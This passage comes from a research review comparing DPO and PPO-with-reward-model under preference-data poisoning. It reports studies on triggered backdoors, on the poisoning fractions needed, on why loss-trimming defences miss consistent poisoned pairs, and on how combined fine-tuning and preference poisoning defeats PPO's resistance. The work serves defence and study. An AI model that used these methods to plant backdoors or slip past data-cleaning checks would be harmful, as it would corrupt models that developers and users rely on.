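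The next table shows how much more harmful DPO policies became when the trigger was present, as measured by a reward model trained on clean data. The policies were measured after five passes over their training data.

| Policy | 0.5% random | 0.5% selected | 1% selected | 4% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.08 | 2.46 | 2.95 | 3.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 1.62 | 4.57 | 3.01 |
| Gemma 7B | −0.12 | 2.49 | 5.00 | 5.25 |

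On Llama 2, poisoning a selected 0.5% of pairs did most of the damage that poisoning a random 4% did. On the other two models, it did about half as much damage as the random 4%, and the attacker had to poison a selected 1% to come close to or exceed the random 4%.

Rando and Tramèr had also tried selecting which pairs to corrupt for PPO, without success. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two stages protect it from selective attacks. But they leave the search for influential pairs in PPO to future work, so a better selection method may exist.

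Attacks without a trigger were much harder. Even when attackers selected which pairs to corrupt, they had to flip about 25% of the labels to match the effect of flipping 50% at random.

Dropping the 10% of pairs with the highest loss missed most of the poisoned ones, whether the attacker had chosen them deliberately or at random. A trigger makes the poisoned pairs consistent with one another, so the model can learn them as a rule and give them positive margins. Trimming, caps and other methods that rely on very negative margins to detect corruption should have the same weakness with either a separate reward model or DPO.

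### How many pairs an attacker has to add

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, reach a theoretical result that points the other way. They ask how many preference pairs an attacker must add to a clean dataset to steer the trained policy to a chosen target. The attacker knows the whole set-up and can create pairs with any feature difference. For log-linear policies and a small tolerance, DPO requires at least about

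λD²/0.28 − n

added pairs. D is the distance between the parameters of the target and the reference model, n is the number of clean pairs, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large parameters.

For a reward model followed by policy training, the paper proves an upper bound on the number of pairs an attacker needs. Comparing this with its lower bound for DPO, the paper concludes that DPO becomes less susceptible relative to the other method as the target moves further from the reference model. Comparing a lower bound with an upper bound can in principle show that one method is harder to attack, which comparing two upper bounds cannot do.

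In practice, the bound is often uninformative. With λ = 1 and D = 10, the first term is about 359, so the formula gives no positive minimum once the dataset has about 359 clean pairs. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is meaningful only if the target is far from the reference model or the clean dataset is small.

The difference between the routes may also come from the penalty. In DPO, λ penalises changes in the policy's parameters, whereas with a separate reward model it penalises the reward weights. If both routes use the same features, the reward weights that produce a policy are β times the change in the policy's parameters. The same λ therefore penalises DPO 1/β² times as strongly, which is 100 times when β is 0.1. If the developer multiplies DPO's λ by β², the two routes solve the same equation and give the same policy from the same data, whether or not the data is poisoned.

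This equivalence assumes exact training with fixed features. In practice, policy training uses sampled answers and stops early, which could make the routes respond differently to an attack.

### Poisoning at more than one stage

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues attacked both routes in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), using the same source of preference data as Pathmanathan and colleagues, with randomly chosen pairs. They tested Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. In the detailed tests that poisoned only the preferences, the attack success rate against DPO on triggered prompts was 92.8% with 1.5% poisoning and 100% with 2%. Against a reward model with PPO, it was near zero even with 5%.

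That resistance depended on clean data in the fine-tuning on example answers that usually precedes preference training. When Sanderson and colleagues poisoned only this earlier stage, clean DPO or PPO afterwards reduced the attack's success to near zero. But when they poisoned 2% of the refusal examples in the earlier stage and 5% of the preferences, the attack succeeded in the larger models trained with PPO. They describe the smallest model as entirely resistant in the text, but a figure caption assigns it results in which the combined attack largely succeeds.

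A likely explanation is that PPO can reinforce only answers that the policy generates. Suppose a policy gives a harmful answer to one in 100,000 triggered prompts. If training samples 10,000 answers to such prompts, there will probably be no harmful answer for the reward model to score. If poisoned fine-tuning raises the rate to one in 100, training will sample about 100 harmful answers, and a corrupted reward can make them more common. DPO doesn't need the policy to generate the harmful answer, because the preference pair already contains it.

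This protection wouldn't extend to a length bias, since an ordinary policy already writes some long answers. It would also weaken for any harmful behaviour that the starting model shows fairly often.

Using both methods in sequence doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. In tests that trained Llama with DPO and then PPO, clean DPO largely suppressed a backdoor from the fine-tuning stage, but a backdoor planted during DPO remained after PPO with a poisoned reward model.

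Sanderson and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary DPO is easier to attack through preference labels alone than PPO with a separate reward model. Pathmanathan and colleagues found no such gap with random poisoning, but they compared the two methods at 10% poisoning and used different models and measures. PPO might resist 5% poisoning and still fail at 10%.

Rewards computed by rules, such as checking a mathematical answer, need no preference labels, so attackers can't corrupt them this way.

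### Robust losses on both routes

The attacks on both routes used ordinary losses, so they don't show how a robust reward model compares with robust DPO. *PoisonBench* (2024) includes a DPO variant for flipped labels, but the alternatives it describes, such as SimPO and SLiC-HF, also train the policy directly. Bukharin and colleagues tested R3M's reward model on robots and its DPO version on language, so any difference between the results could come from either the route or the task.

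The closest to a direct comparison is Chowdhury and colleagues' film-review test, where DPO scored higher than a reward model followed by PPO, both with the rDPO correction (0.99 against 0.94) and without it. But the test used a small model and an easy task, and PPO is sensitive to its settings, so tuning may account for some of the difference.

None of the other studies discussed so far compares a robust reward model with robust DPO on the same language model and labels. As with the DPO variants, a fair test would also compare policies at the same distance from the reference model.
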